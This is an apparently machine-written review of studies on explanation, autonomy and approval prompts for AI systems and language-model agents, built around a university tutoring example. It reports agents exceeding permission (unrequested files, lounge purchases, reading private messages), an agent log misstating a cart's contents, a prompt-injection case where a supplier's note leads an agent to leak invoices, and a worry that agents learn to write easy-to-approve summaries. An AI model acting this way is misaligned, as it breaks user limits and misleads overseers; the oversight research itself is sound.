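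Affect-based trust comes from feeling at ease with a partner rather than from judging it capable. Social presence is the sense of dealing with another being. Faith usually means believing that a system will cope with situations that are new to it.

The ratings can't confirm why players responded this way, but global explanations may have been easy because they hardly change from move to move, so a player can learn them once. A contrastive explanation makes the player think about two moves every time, which could explain the extra effort. It may also have made the agent seem more competent, since players could see which alternative it had ruled out.

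The paper's abstract doesn't describe how the two levels of autonomy differed. It also doesn't report the quality of the players' decisions or any interaction between explanation and autonomy. The results therefore don't show that contrastive explanations would help the officer decide. These explanations could do harm if they made the early-warning system seem more competent than it is. The officer's faith in a system that acts unless she stops it could also rise simply because she sees less of its work.

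With about 16 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between strategies. By the rule of thumb of 16 ÷ d² people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. An observed difference had to be at least about 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance. A true difference of 0.3 standard deviations would reach significance roughly one time in eight, and the observed difference would then be more than twice the true one. The significant differences between strategies may therefore be real but smaller than they looked.

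The comparison between high and low autonomy is more sensitive because all 48 people experience both. It can detect an average change of about 0.4 standard deviations of people's individual changes. But testing for an interaction means comparing the changes in one group of 16 with those in another, so the detectable difference is again about one standard deviation. Even if this experiment found no interaction, the university couldn't assume that an explanation that works when the system recommends works equally well when it acts.

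### The right to adjust the answer

A designer can also leave the system's role as it is and give people more control over its answers. *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) describes three experiments on letting people adjust a system's recommendations and on explaining its reasoning. Being able to adjust the recommendations increased people's trust, their sense of understanding the system and their compliance with its recommendations. Explanations helped people retrace the system's reasoning but made the task more complex. How well they worked depended on the person's ability to handle complex tasks, and for some people they could reduce trust, understanding or compliance.

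As with the switch rate, whether more compliance is good depends on the advice. In the fictional trial with 100 past students, the system was right in 22 of the 34 disagreements and the officer in 12. Suppose a new interface makes her switch to the system's answer in another 10% of the disagreements where it is right and another 10% of those where it is wrong. She gains 2.2 right answers and loses 1.2, a net gain of one per 100 cases. After the software update that reversed the two numbers, the same rise in compliance would leave her with one fewer right answer.

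The same doubt applies when explanations lower compliance. If an officer learns from an explanation that the system counted another student's log-ins, and so cancels the offer, the officer has complied less but made a better decision. Westphal and colleagues treat low compliance as a problem to solve, which makes sense when the system is known to be more accurate than its users. The forecasters studied by Dietvorst and colleagues had such a system, and they used it more readily when they could adjust it slightly.

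The finding about complexity is easier to apply. It agrees with the Mahjong ratings, in which the explanation that raised perceived competence also took the most effort. If officers get a new power to edit offers and a longer explanation to read with each one, they may not have time to use either.

Researchers also mean different things by control. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) asked 181 people to imagine leading a team and to rate how well three applicants fitted a job. Participants rated each applicant, saw an AI system's rating and then gave a final rating. Every group was free to ignore the AI. Zysk and colleagues compare this freedom to Westphal and colleagues' high-control condition, but in their own study it was the low-control condition.

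| What participants did or learned | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| They saw the AI's rating | 0.06 |
| They first set the AI's priorities and chose what information it used | 0.30 |
| They learned that a colleague had used the AI to produce the rating | 0.25 |
| They learned that an experienced colleague had checked the AI's ratings | 0.33 |

The settings weren't connected to anything, the colleague didn't exist, and the experimenters had written all the ratings in advance. Even so, people who had chosen settings moved 30% of the way towards the AI's rating, compared with 6% for those who hadn't. After correction for several comparisons, the effect of choosing settings (p = .023) was not significant, but the effect of the fictional colleague's check (p = .011) was. Each person rated only three applicants and the results varied widely, so both effects could be much smaller than measured.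 If the effect of choosing settings is real, settings that change nothing can make people follow advice they would otherwise have ignored.

*Why should I trust you?* reports two experiments on AI-based consumer services. They varied a different kind of control, namely whether the explanation appeared automatically or when the consumer asked for it. Anyone comparing such studies should check whether people could change the answer, the system's settings, its action or only what was on the screen.

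### A car that asks first

The university's decision concerns control over an action, and the nearest test of that comes from driving. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, put 32 people behind the wheel of a real car facing large projection screens. The simulated car drove itself, and the drivers could not take over. Each person completed four drives of six to eight minutes. Three unexpected events occurred in each drive, such as an approaching police car or a blocked road, and the car responded to each in one of four ways:

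- It acted without an explanation.
- It explained its action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead."
- It explained its action within a second afterwards.
- It explained the situation and asked for permission, for example "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", and acted only if the driver agreed.

Drivers gave significantly higher trust ratings to the car that explained its actions beforehand than to the car that gave no explanation (p = .013), the one that explained afterwards (p = .018) and the one that asked for permission (p = .04). They also preferred the car that explained beforehand to the one that gave no explanation and the one that asked for permission. When Du and colleagues averaged the trust ratings for the two cars that explained their actions, the result was not significantly higher than for the car that gave no explanation. Mental workload and anxiety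 did not differ significantly among the four versions.

The advantage over the car that asked for permission is less certain than it looks. When drivers ranked the four versions by trust at the end of the session, they placed the car that explained beforehand and the car that asked well above the other two, with no significant difference between them. Ratings and rankings correlated at only −0.20, where a perfect match would be −1 because rank 1 means most trusted. Drivers may have judged the car's ability when they rated each drive, but their own position when they ranked all four.

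The ratings may have been lower partly because asking for permission made the car seem less able to decide for itself. Drivers judged the car that asked for permission less intelligent than the one that explained and acted (p = .041). An officer might likewise judge a system less intelligent if it asks her to approve every offer, even if its predictions are just as good.

Du and colleagues found little evidence that giving drivers more control mattered. But the car responded reasonably to every event, so drivers had no mistakes to prevent and the permission step could only add effort. The design also lacked a car that asked for permission without explaining why, so it can't show whether explanations matter more or less when a person has to approve the action. Each version of the car also had its own three events, and some of the differences between versions may be due to those events.

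Du and colleagues also summarise earlier driving studies by Koo and colleagues. In the 2016 study, drivers felt more in control and less anxious when the car announced what it was about to do. In the 2015 study, drivers felt most positive when the car explained only why it was acting, but they drove most safely when it explained both why and how. They drove least safely when it explained only how. Researchers who measured only attitudes would therefore have chosen an explanation that was not the safest.

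Evidence on autonomy and trust also conflicts. In another study cited by Du and colleagues, Rovira and colleagues simulated military command and control and found that people trusted automation more when it had less autonomy. In the Mahjong game, however, people had more faith in the agent with more autonomy. The two studies used different tasks and measured different attitudes, so a designer can't assume that more autonomy will raise or lower trust.

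### Detailed reasons and the feeling of control

Koo and colleagues' drivers felt more in control when they heard an announcement, but detailed reasons slightly reduced that feeling among 557 business students. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave the students ten business scenarios, such as hiring someone or choosing a supplier, each with an AI recommendation. Half the students saw a brief statement, and the other half saw the same recommendation with six to eight bullet points of reasons. After each scenario, they rated seven statements, including "I would have control over the final outcome", on a five-point scale. Margondai and colleagues call the result perceived autonomy, meaning how far people feel that a decision is theirs.

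Students' average rating of how in control they felt was 3.73 with detailed reasons and 3.84 without, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. There is about a 55% chance that a randomly chosen student who saw the brief version would feel more in control than one who saw the detailed version. A difference this large would arise if three in four students with detailed reasons lowered one of their seven answers by one step.

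The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.20 points, so the difference is probably not zero but could be trivial. Margondai and colleagues report tests for six of the ten scenarios. All six differences were in the same direction, but only two were significant, and neither would be after correction for six tests. At the end, students in the two groups rated their autonomy in working with AI almost identically (3.38 and 3.37).

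The paper calls the effect robust. It also recommends adapting explanations to personality, because students who scored high on openness to experience felt slightly more in control with detailed reasons. The evidence for that recommendation is weak. The paper's figures imply a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference between more and less open students, and about 0.08 for the difference between more and less extraverted students, before any correction for the many traits and groups compared. The suggestion that experience protects people is also weakly supported. The effect disappeared among students aged 23 to 25, but the 35 students aged 26 or over showed the largest difference of any age group.

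The 0.11-point drop in how much control students felt is no reason for the officer to withhold explanations. The students only imagined the decisions and did not have to defend them, and both groups had the same power over the outcome. The study did not measure whether feeling less in control made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

The contrast with Koo and colleagues' drivers suggests that explanations may increase people's feeling of control when AI autonomy is high and reduce it when autonomy is low. When a machine acts by itself, advance notice makes its behaviour predictable, so people may feel more in control. When the person makes the decision, eight reasons for one answer may make her feel that someone has already made it for her. This interaction is worth testing, but so far it only reconciles two studies that differ in many other ways.

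Explanations may also change whom people hold responsible. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people estimated prices with AI advice. Explanations were directly associated with adopting fewer false recommendations. But they were also associated with trusting the AI more and assigning it more responsibility, and both of these were associated with adopting more false recommendations. An average effect near zero could therefore result from two sizeable effects that cancel out.

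### Supervising more and less reliable machines

Designers have more reason to let a system act on its own when it is usually right, so it matters whether explanations still help with reliable systems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, asked 54 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group saw only the AI's prediction, a second also saw charts of the two most important features, and a third saw the charts and the AI's confidence as well. Everyone made 20 predictions with each of three AIs, which were right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and learned the right answer after each prediction.

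When the AI was 60% accurate, people who saw the charts followed it more often, whether or not they also saw its confidence. They accepted more of its right predictions, but the number of wrong ones they accepted didn't change significantly. At 75% and 90% accuracy, the extra information had no significant effect on any of these measures. It never significantly improved people's ability to reject wrong predictions, and people who saw all of it took longer to decide, especially when they correctly rejected the AI's answer.

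With 18 people per group, the experiment was likely to detect only differences close to one standard deviation, and each person using the 90%-accurate system saw only two wrong predictions. It therefore can't rule out that explanations help people catch a good system's rare errors, though it does show how hard this is to establish. Those errors are the ones that matter when a system acts unless someone stops it. The experiment varied the AI's reliability but not its autonomy, because the AI only made recommendations.

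Research on operators of unmanned vehicles has the same limitation. Mercado and colleagues, whose study Wang, Yang and colleagues summarise, found that operators performed better and trusted an AI agent more when it disclosed more about its reasoning. This result is more encouraging than those from simple classification tasks, but the study varied what the agent disclosed, not how much it did by itself.

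In the bachelor's thesis *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, Pandeva (2024) used a simulated firefighting robot whose autonomy changed from case to case. Forty people supervised the robot, which sometimes faced a dilemma, such as whether to evacuate a victim or put out the fire first. Its software estimated how morally sensitive each decision was. The robot passed decisions above a threshold to the person and made the rest itself, but the person could reassign any decision.

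Half the participants saw local explanations, which were charts of what had made the particular decision more or less sensitive. The other half read global explanations, which described how often the score passed the threshold in similar conditions. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in satisfaction with the explanations. With 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

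When a system chooses who decides, a global explanation can fail to tell people why it handed them a particular decision. In one of Pandeva's explanations, the robot handed over a decision because its score was above the threshold, and the explanation also included the fact that the score is above the threshold in 30.77% of cases under these conditions. A reader would conclude that the robot usually keeps such decisions, but would not learn why it handed over this one. An early-warning system that passes a difficult record to the officer should therefore explain what made that record difficult.

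### What researchers have combined

The table lists the combinations and the outcomes for which results are available.

| Source | What varied | Outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yuan and Rau | Three explanation strategies and two levels of autonomy | Workload, understanding, trust, fluency | Contrastive explanations took more effort but raised affect-based trust; high autonomy lowered workload and fluency |
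| Westphal and colleagues | The right to adjust recommendations, and explanations | Trust, perceived understanding, compliance | The right to adjust raised all three; explanations had mixed effects |
| Zysk and colleagues | Settings without effect, or a colleague's involvement | Weight of advice | Reliably higher only when a colleague had supposedly checked the advice |
| Du and colleagues | Timing of the explanation, and a request for permission | Trust, preference, workload, anxiety | Explaining beforehand scored best for trust and preference; asking for permission added nothing clear |
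| Margondai and colleagues | Brief or detailed reasons, with the same autonomy | Felt control | Slightly lower with detailed reasons |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Amount of explanation and the AI's accuracy | Decisions, time | More right advice accepted at 60% accuracy; no better rejection of errors |
| Pandeva | Global or local explanations from a robot that shares out decisions | Trust, satisfaction | No significant difference |

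Of these results, only those of Wang, Yang and colleagues show how people dealt with the AI's mistakes, and their AI never acted. The university cannot work out from the others how many wrong offers the officer would stop with a given combination of explanation and autonomy. Most of the others concern attitudes, and fake settings or an announcement may improve those without giving anyone more power.

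### Whether explanation can stand in for control

The share of errors that a person stops is the product of two things:

errors stopped = errors noticed × share of noticed errors that she stops in time.

An explanation can help the officer notice errors, but the veto period and the cancel button limit how many she stops. In the earlier test with planted errors, she noticed 11 of 20 and stopped 7. If a better explanation let her notice 16, she would stop about 10, assuming she stopped the same share of the errors she noticed. If a better cancel button let her stop every error she noticed, she would stop 11 with the same explanation.

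The two multiply, so neither can fully replace the other. If the system sends each offer immediately and reports it afterwards, she stops none, however good the explanation is. She also stops none if she has to approve all forty offers but clicks through them without reading.

Between these extremes, explanations can make up for some lost control. Suppose she notices half of the errors when the system waits for her approval, and so stops half of them. If the system instead acts unless stopped, she reviews only 70% of the offers in time. To stop as many errors as before, she would have to notice 71% of the errors in the offers she reviews (0.50 ÷ 0.70), so the explanation would have to raise her detection rate by 21 percentage points. Heatmaps raised the rate at which factory workers overruled wrong predictions by about ten points, in a task where predictions were easy to check. The university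 should not expect a 21-point improvement for forecasts about students without testing it.

Extending the veto period until she can reach 90% of the offers would take less effort. She would then need to notice 56% of the errors, and a well-designed link to the student's record might enable her to do that. If that isn't possible, the university should keep the approval step for actions that are hard to undo. Officers' reports of more trust or a stronger sense of control would not justify dropping the step.

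Researchers could test the exchange directly by giving one group of officers approval without explanations and another group explanations with a veto, and planting the same errors for both. They would have to decide beforehand how large a drop in errors caught they would accept. With about 64 officers in each group, they would have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of half a standard deviation if both groups caught errors equally well. A single university rarely has that many officers, so a vendor or a group of universities would have to run the test.

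These experiments provide little evidence about how people supervise the language-model agents of 2026, since their participants dealt with one event or one recommendation at a time. The distinction between noticing and stopping still applies. When an agent completes dozens of steps in a few minutes, a log that explains each finished step is like the car that explained a lane change after making it. The officer can use the log to correct the next offer, but not to stop the one the student has already read.

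## Explaining and approving the work of AI agents

Suppose the university hands the whole tutoring scheme to an agent built on a language model. The officer asks it to find first-year students who need tutoring, reserve places for them and email them. The agent reads records, checks the tutors' calendars, drafts emails and moves files, taking forty actions for one batch of students. The officer can't follow all forty as they happen, so the university has to decide when she gets an explanation and what the agent may do before she responds to it.

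### Before, during and after

| When | What the explanation covers | What the officer can still change | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | The plan: which records it will read, how it will choose students, whom it will write to | The goal, the steps and the limits | Mistakes the agent will make while carrying out a good plan |
| At approval | One action, such as the e-mail to student 17 | That action, and perhaps the rest of the run | Everything the agent has already done |
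| Afterwards | The record of all forty actions | Reversible actions, and the instructions for next week | The e-mails that students have read |

If the plan includes sharing a student's file with a lecturer, the officer can forbid it. When asked to approve the sharing, she can first remove the medical notes from the file. If she finds out afterwards from the record, she can only ask the lecturer to delete the file.

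### Editing the plan

Correcting an agent takes the least effort at the planning stage, provided that people can recognise a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, and worked in a simulation.

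Half the participants had to accept the agent's plan, while the others could add, delete, split and rewrite its steps. The agent then either carried out the plan alone or showed each action in turn, so people could accept, comment on or replace it. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct result.

| | Agent carries out the plan alone | Person checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan unchanged | 54% | 53% |
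| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

These overall differences were not statistically significant, and the individual tasks are more informative. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left a transaction out, and nobody who had to accept the plan got a correct result. Only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got one. In the alarm task, the plan was already perfect, and letting people edit it lowered accuracy from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked alone. In the trip task, the plan was also sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Having people check each action raised accuracy from about 5% to 22%. Editing the plan didn't help, because the agent made the mistake while carrying it out.

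He and colleagues also asked whether people trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Of those who saw one of the three flawed plans and could not edit it, 79% to 97% trusted it, depending on the plan and the group. Involving people didn't improve the accuracy of their trust. In all four groups, about half of the judgements about plans matched the plan's quality, and about two-thirds of the judgements about results were right. Questionnaire ratings of trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between groups, but taking part in both stages required more mental effort.

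Newer models probably write fewer flawed plans, so people would have more chances to make a good plan worse by editing it. The officer may therefore do better to add instructions based on what she knows and the agent doesn't, such as "leave out students on sick leave", than to rewrite the plan's technical steps. The experiment didn't test this approach.

### Approving one action

An approval prompt shows the next action, but the reason to refuse may lie in an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing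 in the prompt shows that the report contains the invoices the user wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
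| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the extra information. The last two prompts contained identical facts, and the adjusted difference between them was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Stating the consequence may help, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt. The analysis was exploratory, and half of the requests were unsafe, far more than an officer would see in ordinary work.

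The participants also saw only correct statements of the consequence. In practice, software has to work out the consequences by tracking which data each file came from. The software that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so the officer would get no useful warning for about one in nine. When the same software could block actions by itself, it reduced the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Where a rule is clear enough for software to enforce, a block protects students even when the officer isn't paying attention.

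### Reading the record

People who review an agent's finished run tend to judge whether its approach looks sensible, so they can miss a mistake in one step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that works in a web browser. In the first study, 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent's log when it listed three items added to the cart, although the cart held two.

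In the second study, participants judged finished tasks from three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process was "reasonable". The third study tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only twelve participants, the study can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy. But a university that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the interface a success, even though it did not clearly help people catch more mistakes.

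*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence among 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes passed the checks but contained a defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it. In the officer's case, a bounced e-mail would be a visible failure and a well-written e-mail to the wrong student would be a silent defect.

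A useful record lists what the agent did, based on the software's own log rather than the agent's written reasoning. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), that reasoning may not reliably show why the agent acted.

### Which actions people want to approve

The officer can't approve everything, so it helps to know which actions people most want to see before the agent takes them. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer-science students to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students worked with invented documents and a test e-mail account. After each task, they rated it on five-point scales.

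| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish that the agent would ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an e-mail to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

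The e-mail stood out, although the submission check had higher stakes. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withdrew trust because the e-mail reached another person and nobody could recall it. In the submission check, the agent only named a file, and the student could look at it before acting. The researchers concede that the two tasks differ in several other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of reversibility. It does show that high stakes alone don't make people ask for an approval step.

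They also propose the term "delegation regret" for regretting that an agent acted without permission, even though it did the job well. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the most confusing or risky part of the e-mail task, and most considered the e-mail itself adequate or good. This suggests that the lack of permission bothered them more than errors did, but the e-mail also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may explain some of the lost trust. It is also unclear that the agent lacked permission, because the task was to have it draft and send the message. One student who wanted a safeguard acknowledged having told it to send, but wanted to decide again after seeing the finished text. The agent more clearly exceeded its permission in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that it had saved a file.

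No student tried a version with a preview, so the study doesn't show that a preview would reduce regret or prevent mistakes. Its account of what people care about agrees with the interviews and survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The practitioners consider whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. How closely they watch the agent also depends on how much time they have and how tired they are.

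### Forty approvals or five

Suppose each approval takes the officer 20 seconds. Approving all forty actions takes 13 minutes 20 seconds. If the software lets 35 routine actions through and she reviews only the five consequential ones, she needs 1 minute 40 seconds. She would then have time for a better prompt. People needed 33 seconds for the fullest explanation in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. At that pace, five approvals take less than three minutes and forty take 22.

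Having to approve every action can also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, people had let the software approve actions automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script does to the user's files.

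Suppose one of the 35 "routine" actions moves a student's hospital letter into a folder that every lecturer can open. The software classes moving a file as routine, so the officer never sees the action. If she had reviewed it, she might have caught the mistake 60% of the time. The wrong label therefore raises the chance of exposure from 40% to 100%, and perhaps nobody notices until the student complains.

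The case for going back to forty approvals depends on how often this happens. If one run in a hundred contains such an action, checking the 35 routine actions in all hundred runs takes 19.4 hours and prevents 0.6 incidents. The officer therefore spends about 32 hours for each incident prevented, and probably more with errors this rare. A better remedy is to ask the officer to approve every action that shows personal data to someone new, regardless of its label in the software.

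More generally, asking about a few actions stops more harm than asking about all of them if

(1 − m) × d₅ > d₄₀,

where m is the share of harmful actions that the software wrongly classes as routine, and d₅ and d₄₀ are the shares the officer catches when she sees five prompts or forty. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives one indication of m. A language model sorted 120 tools by their consequences, and a simulated ban on each category then failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. If the officer catches 60% of harmful actions among forty prompts, she would have to catch at least 70% among five to make up for such a filter.

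Yan's experiment gives no sign that people read prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them, though this is plausible. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model screened the actions and left ten to review, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

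| | Approve every action | A model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The screening removed eight harmless prompts and missed nothing, yet people blocked slightly fewer of the actions that went too far. The difference could be due to chance, and 18 prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to hundreds.

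Setting rules worked worst, because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and usually said yes when the assistant asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous ones. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since almost everyone in all three groups welcomed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, which weakens the comparison. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, although those who set rules stopped a third fewer excessive actions than those who had to review every action.

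### More explanation or a fresher reader

These results bear on two proposals for supervising agents. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that people need less routine back-and-forth as agents do more, but more explanation. They propose three kinds:

- **Action-process explanations** cover what the agent will do or has done, in what order and why. If several agents share the work, these explanations name the one responsible for each step.
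- **Uncertainty explanations** cover what the agent assumed, which sources it relied on and where the result is most likely to be wrong.
- **Coordination explanations** cover how several agents divided the work, whether they reached their answers independently and how they settled disagreements.

The third kind addresses a problem that arises when several agents give advice. If three agents agree that student 17 needs tutoring, the officer may take their agreement as confirmation. She should give it less weight if she learns that all three used the same risk score. Jang and Sundar propose letting users choose which explanations they see and when, because too many at once would overwhelm them.

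Mitchell and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies with the person who has to read all this. As the out-of-the-loop problem sets in, she approves more quickly and with less thought. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make careless approval even more likely. The argument extends Bainbridge's worry about plant operators to a system that can adapt to its operator's inattention.

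Both papers recommend fewer routine prompts, but they differ on whether explanation is enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are part of the answer, but argue that reading explanations requires attention, which supervising an agent depletes, and that explanations can also lead people to trust an agent more than they should. They would add deliberate friction, such as asking the officer for her own view first, along with breaks, job rotation and regular practice without AI. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it keeps working.

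Both are position papers without user experiments of their own. The table compares their main claims with the evidence.

| Claim | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Showing an agent's plan and actions helps people supervise it | Fuller prompts went with fewer unsafe approvals; people trusted flawed plans; clearer records raised speed and confidence more than accuracy | Labels for the role of each agent |
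| Explaining uncertainty and coordination prevents undue trust | Related effects in other settings | Both kinds of explanation with people supervising agents |
| Choosing one's explanations preserves control | Choosing the tone and length of a chatbot's answers made people feel more in control | Whether it helps them stop mistakes |
| People approve without reading | Reports of automatic approval; many unsafe approvals in short experiments | How attention changes over months |
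| Supervising agents wears down the skill it needs | Studies of other automation, self-reports, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model | Long-term experiments with people who supervise agents |
| Careless approvals train agents to invite more of them | Related findings on flattering chatbots | Whether the whole loop occurs |

The claim about lost skill is the most important and the hardest to test. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes in Yan's experiment and 45 minutes in Pochampally and colleagues', so neither can show how six months of approvals affect an officer. If the claim is right, better explanations will help staff when they are new but gradually stop helping them. The university could check this by comparing how many planted errors officers catch in their first month and their sixth.

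### Deciding what needs approval

The procedure below combines these findings with judgement, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **List what the agent can do, by effect.** For each action, write down whether it shows information to someone new, spends money, deletes something, changes a record or commits the university, and whether anybody can reverse it.
2. **Ban what the agent never needs.** The tutoring agent has no reason to delete records or withdraw financial aid, so the software should refuse these actions without asking the officer.
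3. **Let it read and draft within limits.** *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for scientific computing, has a usable default. Agents can read logs and change files within the user's project freely, but they need confirmation for riskier changes elsewhere and for submitting a computing job. The platform asks about submissions even if the user has turned off routine prompts. Reading isn't always harmless, though, so the tutoring agent should have access only to the records that the task requires.
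4. **Ask before anything that leaves the workspace or that nobody can take back.** This includes every e-mail to a student, even one with low stakes. The officer can review similar e-mails as a batch, provided that she can open and change each one.
5. **Ask when the software can't classify an action.** An unnecessary prompt costs 20 seconds.
6. **Check a random sample of the routine actions.** If 1% of them have the wrong label, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

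The choice of when to ask mainly determines what the officer sees. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the choice affected people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. Whether she can correct an action depends on the prompt, which should show:

- her original instruction, word for word;
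- the exact action, recipient and content, taken from the software's log and not from the agent's description;
- the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps;
- links to the evidence, with any gaps marked as gaps;
- whether she can reverse the action, and until when;
- buttons to edit it, refuse it or stop the whole run.

The first four follow Hossain and colleagues' design principles, and the last two are additions. For one of the forty actions, the prompt might read: "You allowed lecturers to receive only attendance totals. This e-mail would send Dr Lang a file that includes notes on illness from three students' records. Nobody can recall it once it is sent." The officer can then open the notes and remove them.

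### Detecting approvals that nobody has read

An approval log alone can't show whether the officer read what she approved, but several patterns should prompt a closer look. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't grow when the agent's work becomes more complicated. It is also a warning sign if the officer refuses less and less often, or no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. A 60-word prompt takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, so an approval after two seconds is suspicious.

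Each sign also has an innocent explanation. An experienced officer may recognise a standard e-mail at a glance, and she may refuse less because the agent has improved. Planted errors distinguish these cases from inattention, because an officer who reads quickly but carefully will still catch them. If she normally catches 80% of planted errors, she has only about a 3% chance of missing five or more out of ten. Five misses in ten are therefore a reason to look at her workload, give her a break or rotate the job. As in the earlier test, the software must keep planted e-mails from reaching students.

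Monitoring of this kind is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use it to measure performance. An officer who knows that the software times her can leave each prompt open for 15 seconds while she does something else. The university should therefore use the results to change the number and design of prompts before it blames the person who answers them, especially if several officers miss the same errors.
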